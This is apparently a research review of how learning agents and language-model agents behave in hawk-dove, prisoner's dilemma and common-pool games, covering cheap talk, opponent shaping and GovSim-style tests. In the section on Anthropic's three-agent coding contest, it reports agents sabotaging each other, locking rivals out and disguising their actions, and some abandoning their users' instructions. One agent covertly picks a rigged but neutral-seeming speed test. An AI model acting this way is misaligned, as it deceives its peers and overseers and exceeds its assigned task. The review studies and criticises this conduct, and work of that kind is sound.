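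LOLA has opposite effects in the two games because they reward different replies to aggression. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can't bully a learner into cooperating. It has to make its own cooperation depend on the learner's, and LOLA learners find a strategy close to tit-for-tat. In chicken, unconditional aggression is enough to make a learner yield, so LOLA learners don't need to reciprocate.

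Shaping leads to reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma only when both sides do it. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats each episode as one move in a larger game. It learns by trial and error how its strategy in one episode changes the other agent's strategy in later ones. Against an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51, better than mutual cooperation, while the learner averaged −2.14, worse than mutual defection. Two M-FOS agents learned something close to tit-for-tat and got −1.01 each, after training in which they first played ordinary learners and then played each other more and more often.

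Later work also found exploitation. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), shaping agents reached extortion-like policies in longer matrix games and in a coin-collecting grid game. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that agents trained against ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma came close to the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson derived mathematically.

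When M-FOS agents played chicken against each other, they avoided crashes and averaged −0.01. That average doesn't show whether both swerved or one always gave way, since both give the same mean. Against LOLA, the result depended on which agent committed first. M-FOS normally started from a random strategy, and LOLA exploited it, scoring 0.87 to M-FOS's −0.94. When M-FOS could also choose its starting strategy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

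Hutter treated the choice of learner as a game between the people who deploy them. In a prisoner's dilemma, designers benefit from choosing a LOLA learner with a moderate η of 3, and two such learners get 29.8 points each out of a possible 30. Designers also have a reason to choose this setting in chicken, where it beats an η of 1 by 33 points to 9.8, but two such learners average only about 21. Hutter found a range of η in which two LOLA learners would most likely both swerve, but only if they calculated the predicted step exactly. With the approximation that LOLA originally used, large values of η again produced agents that kept going straight because each expected the other to give way.

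An agent can't avoid these clashes just by thinking further ahead than its opponent. A later revision of *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested an agent that modelled its opponent's reasoning in a repeated game of chicken. The agent beat an ordinary adaptive learner but clashed with one that used shaping. The paper recommends keeping several models of the opponent and choosing between them based on the opponent's behaviour.

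## How do language-model agents behave in contests over a resource?

A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose its actions. Before each round of a game, the agent receives a text with the rules and the earlier moves, and it replies with its next move. Unlike Q-learners, most language-model agents keep the same model throughout, so only the text they read changes between rounds.

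Many tests of language-model agents use the prisoner's dilemma, and fewer use hawk-dove payoffs. In the hawk-dove tests, agents often hold back more than single-round theory predicts, but there is little evidence that they do so by playing tit-for-tat.

### Sharing together, then fighting together

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026), Lorè, Zhu and Heydari had pairs of identical agents play four repeated games, including snowdrift. The agents used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards: Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B.

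The snowdrift payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. These are the standard hawk-dove payoffs with V = 4 and C = 6, plus one point each. The prompt gave the payoffs, called the moves A and B, and didn't name the game. Each pair played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. Lorè and colleagues also set the game in six different stories, one neutral and the others about business, the environment, social life, a team and international relations. With 100 pairs for each story, every model played 600 games of snowdrift without messages and 600 with them.

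With these payoffs, a pair loses points only by fighting. Two agents that share get 3 each, and when one takes everything, they get 5 and 1, which also averages 3. The average payoff is therefore 3 points multiplied by the fraction of rounds without a fight.

Without messages, Qwen and Granite agents changed their move almost every round. In 583 of 600 Qwen pairs and 526 of 599 Granite pairs, both agents switched at every opportunity. In most of these pairs (88% for Qwen and 80% for Granite), the two agents made the same move each round, so they alternated between sharing and fighting.

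A pair that switches in phase, with both agents taking the resource in one round and both yielding in the next, averages 1.5 points a round, half of what it could get. Two agents that each chose by coin toss would average 2.25. The other pairs that switched every round were out of phase, so one agent took the resource while the other yielded, and they averaged the full 3 points.

Gemma and Falcon agents were less regular. Gemma agents changed their move 54% of the time and Falcon agents 43%, and Lorè and colleagues don't report the same joint cycle for them.

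### Why identical agents fail to take turns

Taking turns would have been stable in this game, because an agent whose turn it is to yield would do worse by fighting. But to start taking turns, the agents have to move differently at least once, which is difficult because both run on the same model and read the same history after a round in which both shared. If the model almost always chooses the same move after that history, their next moves will almost always match too.

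Two agents that both switch moves every round take turns only if their opening moves differ. Among the pairs that switched every round, 11.8% of Qwen pairs and 20.3% of Granite pairs took turns. If each agent chooses the more common opening move with probability p, independently of its partner and regardless of the story, a pair's openings differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The observed rates then correspond to a p of about 94% for Qwen and 89% for Granite. If agents had chosen their openings by coin toss, half the pairs would have taken turns.

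Neill's random alternator avoids the problem by tossing a coin whenever both agents have just made the same move. A visible difference between the agents would also work, such as a number that determines who goes first.

In 69 Qwen pairs and 107 Granite pairs, the agents swapped roles every round, and none of the familiar rules explains this. Two tit-for-tat agents that open with the same move repeat it forever, and two win-stay, lose-shift agents settle on sharing after at most one fight. Agents that played the best reply to their partner's last move would alternate together between fighting and sharing if they opened alike, and would keep their roles, with one dominating, if they opened differently.

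The cycle also appeared in Harmony, a game in which sharing is the better move whatever the partner does. Both agents switched at every opportunity in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs and 498 of 600 Granite pairs, so the switching can't have been a response to the payoffs.

An agent that tends to avoid repeating its last answer would produce this pattern. Lorè and colleagues mention that possibility but don't identify the cause, because they didn't vary how the prompt presented earlier rounds.

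*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, an August 2026 post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives other examples of agents making the same choice. In one test, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their code branches the same name. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which reduced their rewards.

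Similarity can also help agents hold back. Anthropic had between three and eight agents set prices for the same product, and each could win customers by undercutting the others. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by round three, and those without one still matched each other's public prices to the penny. This restraint helped the sellers at their customers' expense. Identical agents can keep prices level easily because they all have to do the same thing, whereas taking turns requires them to act differently.

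### What short messages changed

In the other half of Lorè and colleagues' games, each agent wrote one sentence before every round, and both agents saw both messages before either moved. The messages didn't bind anyone or affect the payoffs, so game theorists would call them cheap talk.

The table shows the snowdrift results without and with messages. Restraint is the percentage of moves that were dove.

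| Model | Chance of switching moves | Restraint | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.5% → 12.6% | 50% → 92% | 1.70 → 2.92 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 98.5% → 19.1% | 50% → 81% | 1.84 → 2.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% → 25.8% | 70% → 82% | 2.64 → 2.74 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 42.5% → 30.3% | 77% → 83% | 2.81 → 2.87 |

With messages, average restraint across the four models rose from 61.57% to 84.44%, and the average payoff from 2.246 to 2.808 points a round. Fights fell from 25% of rounds to 6%, which accounts for the whole gain in payoff. Rounds in which one agent took everything also fell, from 27% to 18%, so the messages mostly led pairs to share steadily rather than agree to take turns taking everything.

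Even without messages, these agents played dove far more often than the single-round theory predicts. With V = 4 and C = 6, a large population would settle at one-third doves. However, Qwen and Granite reached 50% dove only because they alternated between dove and hawk, and many of their hawk moves came in the same round as the other player's.

Surprisingly, the messages led to sharing, even though a promise to share is hard to trust in snowdrift. An agent that believes its partner will share can get 5 points instead of 3 by taking the resource. An agreement about who takes the resource this time would be easier to keep, for the same reason that taking turns is stable. With these payoffs, repetition can make a promise to share credible if δ is at least 1/2. But agents must also expect to lose something if they break the promise, and the experiment doesn't show that they did.

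The promise's wording accounted for only part of its effect on Qwen, which also responded to who had apparently written the text. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded decisions from all four games, changing only the text just before each move. The partner's real message lowered Qwen's expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. A few unrelated statements, such as "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points. But when the prompt presented the same statements as a message from the partner, they raised it by 8.2 points.

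Messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points across the four games, but replaying the partner's latest message had almost no effect. The improvement probably built up over several rounds, as each new prompt included a history of steadier play.

The partner's last move also mattered. In one test, the message said either that the partner would pursue mutual benefit or that it would put its own score first. For Gemma, the selfish message led to 11.9 points more switching than the cooperative one if the partner had just played move A (dove in snowdrift), but 24.3 points less if it had played the other move. So the agents responded to their partners, though not necessarily by copying them.

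In the prisoner's dilemma, Lorè and colleagues also removed a component of Qwen's internal activity that distinguished cooperative messages from selfish ones. Removing it at one layer raised switching from 6% to 70%. They didn't remove a random component for comparison, so removing other components might have a similar effect.

Across all four games, messages cut switching from 63.8% to 18.9%. The reduction was statistically significant in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and story. Switching rose significantly in five others, including Falcon's snowdrift game when the story presented it as a social interaction.

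### Training one model to make another yield

All of these agents kept the same model throughout. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi instead trained language models through play, as other researchers had done with simpler learners. They used gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, in a repeated game of chicken. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and −5, the same as in the running example with C raised to 14 and one point added to each.

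The first experiment paired two ordinary learners. Each took the rules and the previous round's moves as input and updated its model after every 20-round game. In all ten training runs, one learner ended up going straight and the other swerving. In each run, one scored about 3 points and the other about 1. Each learner averaged 2 points over the ten runs, the same as if both had always swerved.

Garcia Segura and colleagues then replaced one learner with an opponent-shaping agent, or shaper, based on methods such as M-FOS. The shaper received a running count of past outcomes and updated its model only after five games, while its opponent updated after each game.

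The shaper soon stopped swerving, and its opponent learned to swerve instead. After training, the shaper earned 2.98 points a round and the opponent earned 1.01. The shaper still earned 2.95 against an opponent that initially swerved only about a quarter of the time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, shaping hurt the opponent more. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and got 1 point each, while a shaper got 3.96 and left its opponent with 0.10. As in the earlier work on shaping, aggression alone was enough in chicken, but in the prisoner's dilemma the shaper had to keep its opponent cooperating.

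When ordinary learners played each other, one came to dominate the other, and when a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper took the dominant role, so neither result is reciprocity. Garcia Segura and colleagues always matched a shaper with an ordinary learner in these tests, so the tests don't show whether two shapers would crash, as two LOLA learners usually did in earlier work on chicken.

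In a control test, the letters used to label moves could decide which learner dominated, because the untrained model favoured some letters over others and training enlarged that small difference. One ordinary learner also received a count of the outcomes so far in the current game. It became the dominant player in 80% of runs when the other player's moves were labelled S and G. When the researchers changed those labels to N and M, it ended up yielding every time, even though it still had the count.

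### Neighbours, personalities and memory

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, November 2025) put 50 agents on a network, where each played only against its neighbours. The study used LLaMA-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and gave each agent one of 16 Myers-Briggs personality descriptions. The agents played 20 rounds of snowdrift with the same payoffs as in the cheap-talk study.

The table compares four kinds of network. In the regular network, every agent had four neighbours. The small-world networks had an orderly layout with some links redirected at random. In the scale-free network, a few agents had many more neighbours than the rest.

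| Network | Cooperation rate | Payoff per agent per round |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.568 | 11.14 |
| Small-world, 10% of links redirected | 0.480 | 10.55 |
| Small-world, 50% of links redirected | 0.440 | 10.13 |
| Scale-free | 0.503 | 10.05 |

Qiu defines the cooperation rate in his main results as the share of links on which both agents cooperate, and he presumably uses the same measure here. An agent with four neighbours can expect at most 12 points a round if nobody fights. The payoffs therefore imply that about 7% of meetings ended in a fight in the regular network and about 16% in the most heavily rewired one.

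Qiu suggests that tightly knit groups in the regular network protect cooperation and that random shortcuts expose them to exploitation. His measurements don't fit this explanation. Of the four networks, the regular one had the lowest clustering, which measures how often an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, at 0.090. The lightly rewired one had the highest, at 0.343. Something other than clustering must therefore have made the regular network more cooperative.

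This effect also differs from the one researchers found in the earlier grid models, where agents copied successful neighbours. Qiu's agents kept their personalities throughout and changed only how they played.

Those personalities largely determined how often the agents cooperated in his prisoner's dilemma tests. Agents with "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time, and those with "thinking" types 22%. Agents given no personality information about themselves or their opponents cooperated only 7% of the time.

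Qiu also removed the record of previous moves from pairs of agents playing the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation stayed at about 49%. An agent that can't see its partner's previous moves can't play tit-for-tat, so reciprocity doesn't seem to have been necessary for that level of cooperation. (The average could still hide changes in particular pairs, with some cooperating more and others less.)

Information about the wider group mattered more. When Qiu stopped telling agents on the regular network how their neighbours had behaved overall, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 0.478 to 0.242. These agents seem to have responded more to how their neighbours generally behaved than to what a particular partner had done.

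### Resemblance to tit-for-tat

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, looked more directly for known strategies. They ran 10,000 prisoner's dilemma games between copies of the same model, using five commercial models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B-A22B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. The agents knew in advance that each game would last ten rounds.

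The researchers compared every agent's moves with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift. When no rule matched exactly, a classifier trained on simulated players picked the closest. About 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay-lose-shift labels came from games with no exact match. A claim that a model "plays tit-for-tat" may therefore mean only that its moves look more like tit-for-tat than like the other three rules.

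Exact matches can also mislead. If both agents cooperate in all ten rounds, their moves don't show whether either would have retaliated against a defection. To find out, a researcher has to make one of them defect.

Han and colleagues also found that an agent's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, copies the partner's last move. The finding is consistent with the cheap-talk study, in which Qwen and Granite switched moves regardless of what their partner had done.

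### Scale, persona and layout

Han and colleagues mainly wanted to see what happens when every payoff is multiplied by the same number. In theory, nothing should change. In hawk-dove, for example, the share of hawks in a population depends on V/C, so doubling both V and C leaves it the same. Han and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma, stated the payoffs as penalties, and multiplied them by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

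Cooperation changed in every model. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points more an agent cooperated when the prompt called it cooperative instead of selfish.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation | Persona effect when no penalty exceeded 1 | Persona effect at larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
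| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger. Claude's cooperation rate changed by only 8 points. The models often changed in opposite directions, so much of the change cancels out in an average over all five.

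Strangely, every model cooperated more at the smallest scales when its persona prompt called it selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at larger scales too. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, so the models may have read "cooperative" as helping the police, but the data don't show whether they did.

Within each model, the effect of payoff scale also depended on the language of the prompt, and was about twice as large in some languages as in others. The translations may explain part of this difference, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but told agents to maximise a reward.

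Even the layout of an agent's instructions can affect how often it cooperates. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026). They told gpt-5.2 that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, and formatted this description as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, changing only the layout changed the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points.

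The same change moved another leading model by only 1 point. Besides gpt-5.2, Ye and colleagues tested claude-haiku-4-5, gemini-2.5-flash and deepseek-v3.2. They also varied how the instructions framed the game and how the prompt presented the agent's memory. The large shifts they highlight came from persona layout and framing. They conclude that researchers need to test robustness separately for each model and each claim.

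The cheap-talk study does not test the effect of memory format. If Qwen and Granite switch because of how the prompt lists their last answer, a different layout could end the cycle without any messages. The effect of messages on these two models is more robust, since it went in the same direction in all four games and under all six stories.

The shaper still exploited its opponent when Garcia Segura and colleagues presented the payoffs as a table in one test and reversed the order of the actions in another. Training probably helps, because rewards can correct a bias that comes from the prompt's wording. But the test with different letters showed that wording can still determine which of two ordinary learners dominates.

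Given these checks, the exact rates of restraint in untrained models are hard to generalise. A figure such as 61.57% comes from four small models with particular prompts. Most of the evidence on scale and layout comes from the prisoner's dilemma, so nobody can use that evidence to correct a hawk-dove result.

### Three copies with conflicting instructions

In a matrix game, researchers choose the payoffs and offer the agent two moves. Anthropic also tested a contest in which agents could use ordinary computer tools. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert the same Python program into a different programming language. The program ran on a computer that all three could access, and none of them knew at first that the others existed.

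Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. It sorted them by how the conflict ended.

| Outcome | What happened | Closest hawk-dove outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | A hawk wins the fight |
| Passivity | All but one agent stopped taking part | Dominance |
| Truce | All agents agreed on a way to end the conflict | Sharing, or a convention about who yields |
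| Not settled | The conflict continued until time ran out | Hawks keep fighting |

With every model, the agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began sabotaging each other's work. They blocked access and sometimes disguised what they were doing.

The outcome of these conflicts depended strongly on the model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

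Agents that reached a truce had often worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions rather than attacking them. They then explained the problem in shared files or notes attached to their code, removed their own harmful changes, asked a human to decide, and in some cases apologised.

The 98% figure describes how the conflicts ended, not how restrained the agents were before then. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, gave the others their access back, and then agreed on a truce with them. Anthropic says Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before settling the conflict productively. It concludes that a model's ability to carry out tasks doesn't determine how well it coordinates, and that more capable models can use force more quickly.

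In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare how fast the program ran in each language and let the winner decide. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and conceded to the Rust agent, giving up their users' instructions. But the Rust agent had looked for a test that would seem neutral and still favour Rust. Its written reasoning included a warning not to look as if it had chosen the test for that purpose.

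### How well hawk-dove describes the conflict

The agents' situation resembled a hawk-dove game. Only one language's version could replace the original program, so the agents couldn't all succeed, and if they kept undoing each other's work, nobody would have a usable program. In one episode, a Mythos Preview agent weighed this danger against the harm of locking out what might be real colleagues.

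The speed test worked like an ownership rule. It gave the agents a signal for which one would continue and which would yield, so the fight ended without anyone having to win it. But unlike order of arrival at a resource, this signal was chosen by the agents themselves, so an agent could gain by proposing a test that favored it.

The early sabotage resembles what happens to two tit-for-tat agents after a mistake. An agent that unknowingly overwrites another's work looks aggressive, and an agent that retaliates confirms the other's suspicion. Forgiveness can end such a feud, but these agents could also end it by finding out why the others had acted that way.

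The comparison is limited because Anthropic didn't set any payoffs, so we don't know whether these agents would rather yield than keep fighting. That preference distinguishes hawk-dove from the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cared only about following its instructions might see no difference between yielding and an endless conflict, since it would fail either way. It would have a reason to yield if it also cared about damage to the program.

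The agents also had no obvious way to share. Two doves can split a resource, but if all three agents stand down, the conversion stays unfinished. That might still be the best result for the people who gave the instructions, because they can then correct the contradiction, whereas players in the hawk-dove game can't ask someone else to decide.

Force also worked differently than in repeated hawk-dove, where an agent that loses one round can retaliate in the next. An agent that has lost access to the shared computer can't retaliate, so whoever locks out the others first may win outright. The contest is therefore more like Leibo and colleagues' apple-picking game, where an agent could remove a rival and collect apples alone.

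All three agents in each episode also ran on the same model. A truce between three copies of Mythos 5 doesn't show how Mythos 5 would fare against Opus 4.6, which might keep using force after Mythos 5 had stopped. A population of doves likewise does well until a hawk arrives. To test whether this kind of restraint can last, Anthropic would have to put different models in the same episode.

The evidence comes from one scenario that Anthropic designed, ran on its own models and described in a post without peer review. The post includes results unflattering to the company, such as sabotage by every model, but outside researchers haven't yet confirmed the 98% truce rate.

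## Do groups of language-model agents preserve a common pool?

Most groups of language-model agents tested in 2024 emptied the common pool, often in the first month. An emptied pool cannot regrow, so these groups could not recover, whereas the agents in Anthropic's migration test could still make peace after sabotaging each other for hours. Newer models do better when the pool regrows by more than the agents need, but most groups still run it down when it regrows by less.

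### The original GovSim results

The standard test is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a resource for up to twelve months in one of three settings. In the fishery, they choose how many tons of fish to catch from a lake that holds up to 100 tons. In the pasture, they choose how many sheep to graze on 100 hectares of grass, and each sheep eats one hectare a month. In the pollution setting, they own factories on a river and choose how many pallets of goods to make, each of which pollutes 1% of the water.

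All three settings are mathematically the same as the five-agent pool worked through earlier, in which whatever is left doubles after each round and each agent can take 10 units per round indefinitely.

The agents choose their harvests privately and at the same time. They then see how much each agent took and can talk freely before the resource regrows. If the resource falls below 5 units, it collapses and stays empty.

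Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each setting, for 15 runs per model. With GPT-4o, the resource lasted all twelve months in 8 of the 15 runs (53.3%), the highest rate of any model. The rate was 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for GPT-4 Turbo, 20% for Qwen-110B and 6.7% for GPT-4. With the other eight models in the main comparison, the resource never lasted the full twelve months.

Four of those eight took an average of 20 units per agent in the first month, which emptied the pool. Claude 3 Haiku's agents also divided it almost equally, scoring 91 out of 100 for equality. In hawk-dove terms, all the agents in that group played hawk at once, so there were no doves to exploit.

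### How newer models do

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and several researchers have tried newer ones in variants of GovSim. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool of $120 that also doubled each round. Each agent could take up to $30 a round, and the agents couldn't talk. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B each kept the pool from collapsing for twelve rounds in all five runs. The sixth model in the main comparison, o4-mini, did so in only two.

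Even GPT-4o mini had a perfect score here, while the larger GPT-4o survived only about half the time in GovSim, so the higher scores are hard to attribute to rapid progress alone. The payoffs probably explain part of the difference. Each agent here earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves behind. Taking $3 more therefore earns an agent 1 point and loses it 0.75, a net gain of only 0.25, not counting the damage to later rounds. In GovSim, an agent keeps everything it takes and earns nothing from what it leaves until the next harvest.

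In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) stayed closer to the original fishery. He tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that catches less has to make up the difference from its savings, and drops out for good if it can't. In two of the three versions, the lake's capacity also shrinks during the game.

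The table shows how 40 groups did in each version when they could talk but had no power to make rules.

| Final capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch | What five agents need | Fishery and at least one agent last 12 rounds | Fishery lasts and nobody starves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 20% | 5% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 20% | 0% |

Even with plenty of fish, more than a quarter of the groups lost the fishery or all their agents. In the version that ends at 65, the early surplus is just enough to cover the later shortage, so a group that saved it could have survived intact, but only two of 40 did.

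*Draining the Energy Commons*, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), identifies more exactly where restraint fails. Four copies of one model act as households that generate electricity by day and need it at night. Each is 2.75 kWh short every night, so together they want 11 kWh from a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh. The reserve regrows fastest when it is half full. Agents can also switch off some of their own demand or contribute part of their daytime surplus, but they can't talk to each other or see what the others took.

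The researchers changed only how fast the reserve regrew. When regrowth peaked at 13.75 or 11 kWh a round, all three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) kept the reserve at or very near the level where it regrows best. At 10 kWh, all three let it fall below that level. At 9.17 kWh, the reserve was effectively empty by round 24 in 29 of 30 runs.

The agents didn't need to give up much to prevent this. In the harshest condition, their combined demand exceeded what the reserve could replace at its peak by 1.83 kWh a round. Divided among the four households, that is less than 5% of what each uses in a night.

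A group's survival rate depends as much on the game as on the model. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) put eight agents in a version of GovSim where the stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3. Without a leader, GPT-4o groups never lasted the six rounds. The same model has now scored 0%, 53% and 100% in three similar games.

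### Failing to see the collapse coming

An agent may take too much because it doesn't work out the consequences. Piatti and colleagues tested this by asking each model, outside the simulation, how much it would harvest on its own. The models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Their accuracy on this test accounted for 92% of the differences between models in how long their groups survived.

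The energy study also suggests that the models were short-sighted. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested users would do under the same rules. If each later round counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, these users preserve the reserve in all four conditions. If it counts 0.90 times as much, they drain it about as far as the models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain why the models drained the reserve.

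The households also suffered from their own choices. At the fastest rate of depletion, they had to buy over 93% of their emergency power in the second half of the game. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim that the models discount the future at some internal rate, because poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve regrows, or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same curve.

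Higher reasoning effort clearly helped only Gemini, which suggests that poor planning is not the whole problem. Gemini's average shortfall below the best reserve level dropped from 46% to 10%. GPT's shortfall rose from 39% to 46% and Grok's stayed at about 58%, but neither change was statistically significant.

Agents that can correctly answer questions about how much is safe to take may still empty the pool. Borah gave models 50 such questions. GPT-4o-mini got every one right, yet groups of GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the pool within a round or two once one agent had the power to take everything.

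### Choosing to take more

Other agents may understand the pool well and still leave restraint to the rest of the group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write a strategy for a 20-round game and then turn it into code. Half the prompts asked for a "collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half asked for a "selfish" one. The finished code plays without calling the model again, so a group can have up to 256 members.

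Willis and colleagues used a common-pool game in which a restrained player takes half of its equal share of the stock and a greedy player takes its whole share. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more.

| Group size | Users with a collective attitude | Welfare, from worst (0%) to best (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 91% |
| 64 | 19% | 15% |

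Group size matters so much because of the rules of the game. Starting from a full pool, one greedy player among four lowers the next round's stock by about 16% and bears much of that loss itself, while one among 64 lowers it by less than 1% and still doubles its own harvest. Small groups also vary more by chance, so some consist entirely of restrained players and do so well that others copy them.

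Free-riding can spread even if no model prefers it, as long as users copy whatever earns the most. The result depends on how strongly users favour higher earners when they copy, although larger groups remained riskier when Willis and colleagues varied this. Even without imitation, groups of 64 made up only of Gemini's collective strategies reached just 50% of the possible welfare, so asking a model for an altruistic strategy didn't reliably produce one that preserved the pool.

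Models that reason before answering sometimes free-ride more than other models. Borah describes a 2025 experiment in which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a public goods game where players could pay to punish each other. The reasoning models contributed less often and opted out of costly punishment more often, which lowered both their own payoffs and the group's.

But more reasoning doesn't always lead to free-riding. It helped Gemini preserve the energy reserve, and it also helped groups in one of Rehm's tests of scarcity. The effect may depend on the game. In a public goods game that starts afresh every round, an agent that reasons carefully will see that it does better by not contributing. If the game uses a pool that regrows, the agent can also see that taking too much destroys its own future harvest.

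### Making the same choice at once

A shared resource can also fail when every agent does something that would be harmless if only one did it. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, and they quickly set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

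This is congestion, since earlier use doesn't reduce the system's capacity. It still resembles a hawk-dove game with many players. A single agent that keeps asking finishes its jobs sooner, but when many agents do this, they finish almost none.

Anthropic presents the flood of the job queue as another case of copies of a model making the same choice, which is plausible. But the figures come from a single run, and people, who aren't copies of each other, also flood a booking site when tickets go on sale. A run that mixed different models would show how much of the flood came from the agents sharing a model.

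The same doubt applies to the first-month collapses in GovSim. All five agents ran on the same model, received the same instructions and used a setting that makes a model's output as predictable as possible. If one agent decided to take 20 tons, the rest probably did too. A more varied group might have included a few cautious fishers, but they wouldn't have saved the lake if the others emptied it.

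### Talk and reminders

Conversation helps agents in GovSim preserve the shared resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs, the agents overused the resource by 22% more. In most conversations, the agents had settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

The agents hardly ever threatened each other. In their discussions, 54% of remarks were negotiation, 45% shared information, and 1% fell into a category that covered punishment and excuses. GPT-4 Turbo sorted the remarks, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with its detailed labels 72% of the time. An agent that had taken too much usually avoided the subject. The groups that lasted relied much more on an agreed quota than on retaliation.

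Piatti and colleagues also added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink next month. They call this universalisation, after the moral question "What if everybody did that?" Average survival rose by four months out of twelve compared with the same models without the sentence.

The effect may owe as much to arithmetic as to morality, since the sentence states the sustainable amount and the agent doesn't have to calculate it. Unlike tit-for-tat, the sentence stays the same whether or not the other agents have kept to their share, so it gives no agent a reason to fear being greedy.

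### Leaders and laws

The table gives survival rates with and without several larger changes. Faulkner and colleagues define survival as the resource lasting all six rounds. Their figures are for groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful. Rehm defines survival as the fishery lasting twelve rounds with nobody starving.

| Change | Control | Survival without it | Survival with it | Does it respond to past conduct? |
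|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader (Faulkner and colleagues) | No leader | 0% | 63% | Voters can replace the leader |
| Permanent leader who values the group (Faulkner and colleagues) | No leader | 0% | 90% | No |
| Agents write laws, plenty of fish (Rehm) | No laws | 52.5% | 75% | Depends on the law |
| Agents write laws, too few fish (Rehm) | No laws | 0% | 2.5% | Depends on the law |
| Laws plus longer reasoning, too few fish (Rehm) | Laws only | 2.5% | 27.5% | Depends on the law |
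| Laws plus a stocked treasury, too few fish (Rehm) | Laws only | 2.5% | 27.5% | Depends on the law |
| One agent can pass laws alone, too few fish (Rehm) | Majority vote | 2.5% | 15% | Depends on the law |

In Faulkner and colleagues' elections, four candidates each propose a policy every round, and the other agents vote. The candidates' instructions give them different attitudes, from altruistic to competitive. Every agent sees the winning policy before the harvest but still decides how much to take. Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6% longer than groups without them, and their total harvest was 55.4% larger.

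Groups with elected leaders also lasted about 35% longer than groups with a permanent one. That average includes groups with competitive permanent leaders, and none of those GPT-4o groups survived. In both main GPT-4o comparisons and a larger one with 20 GPT-4.1 agents, groups whose permanent leader valued the group's reward did better than the average group with elected leaders. Voting seems to keep a group from getting stuck with a bad leader, but it doesn't help a group that already has a good one.

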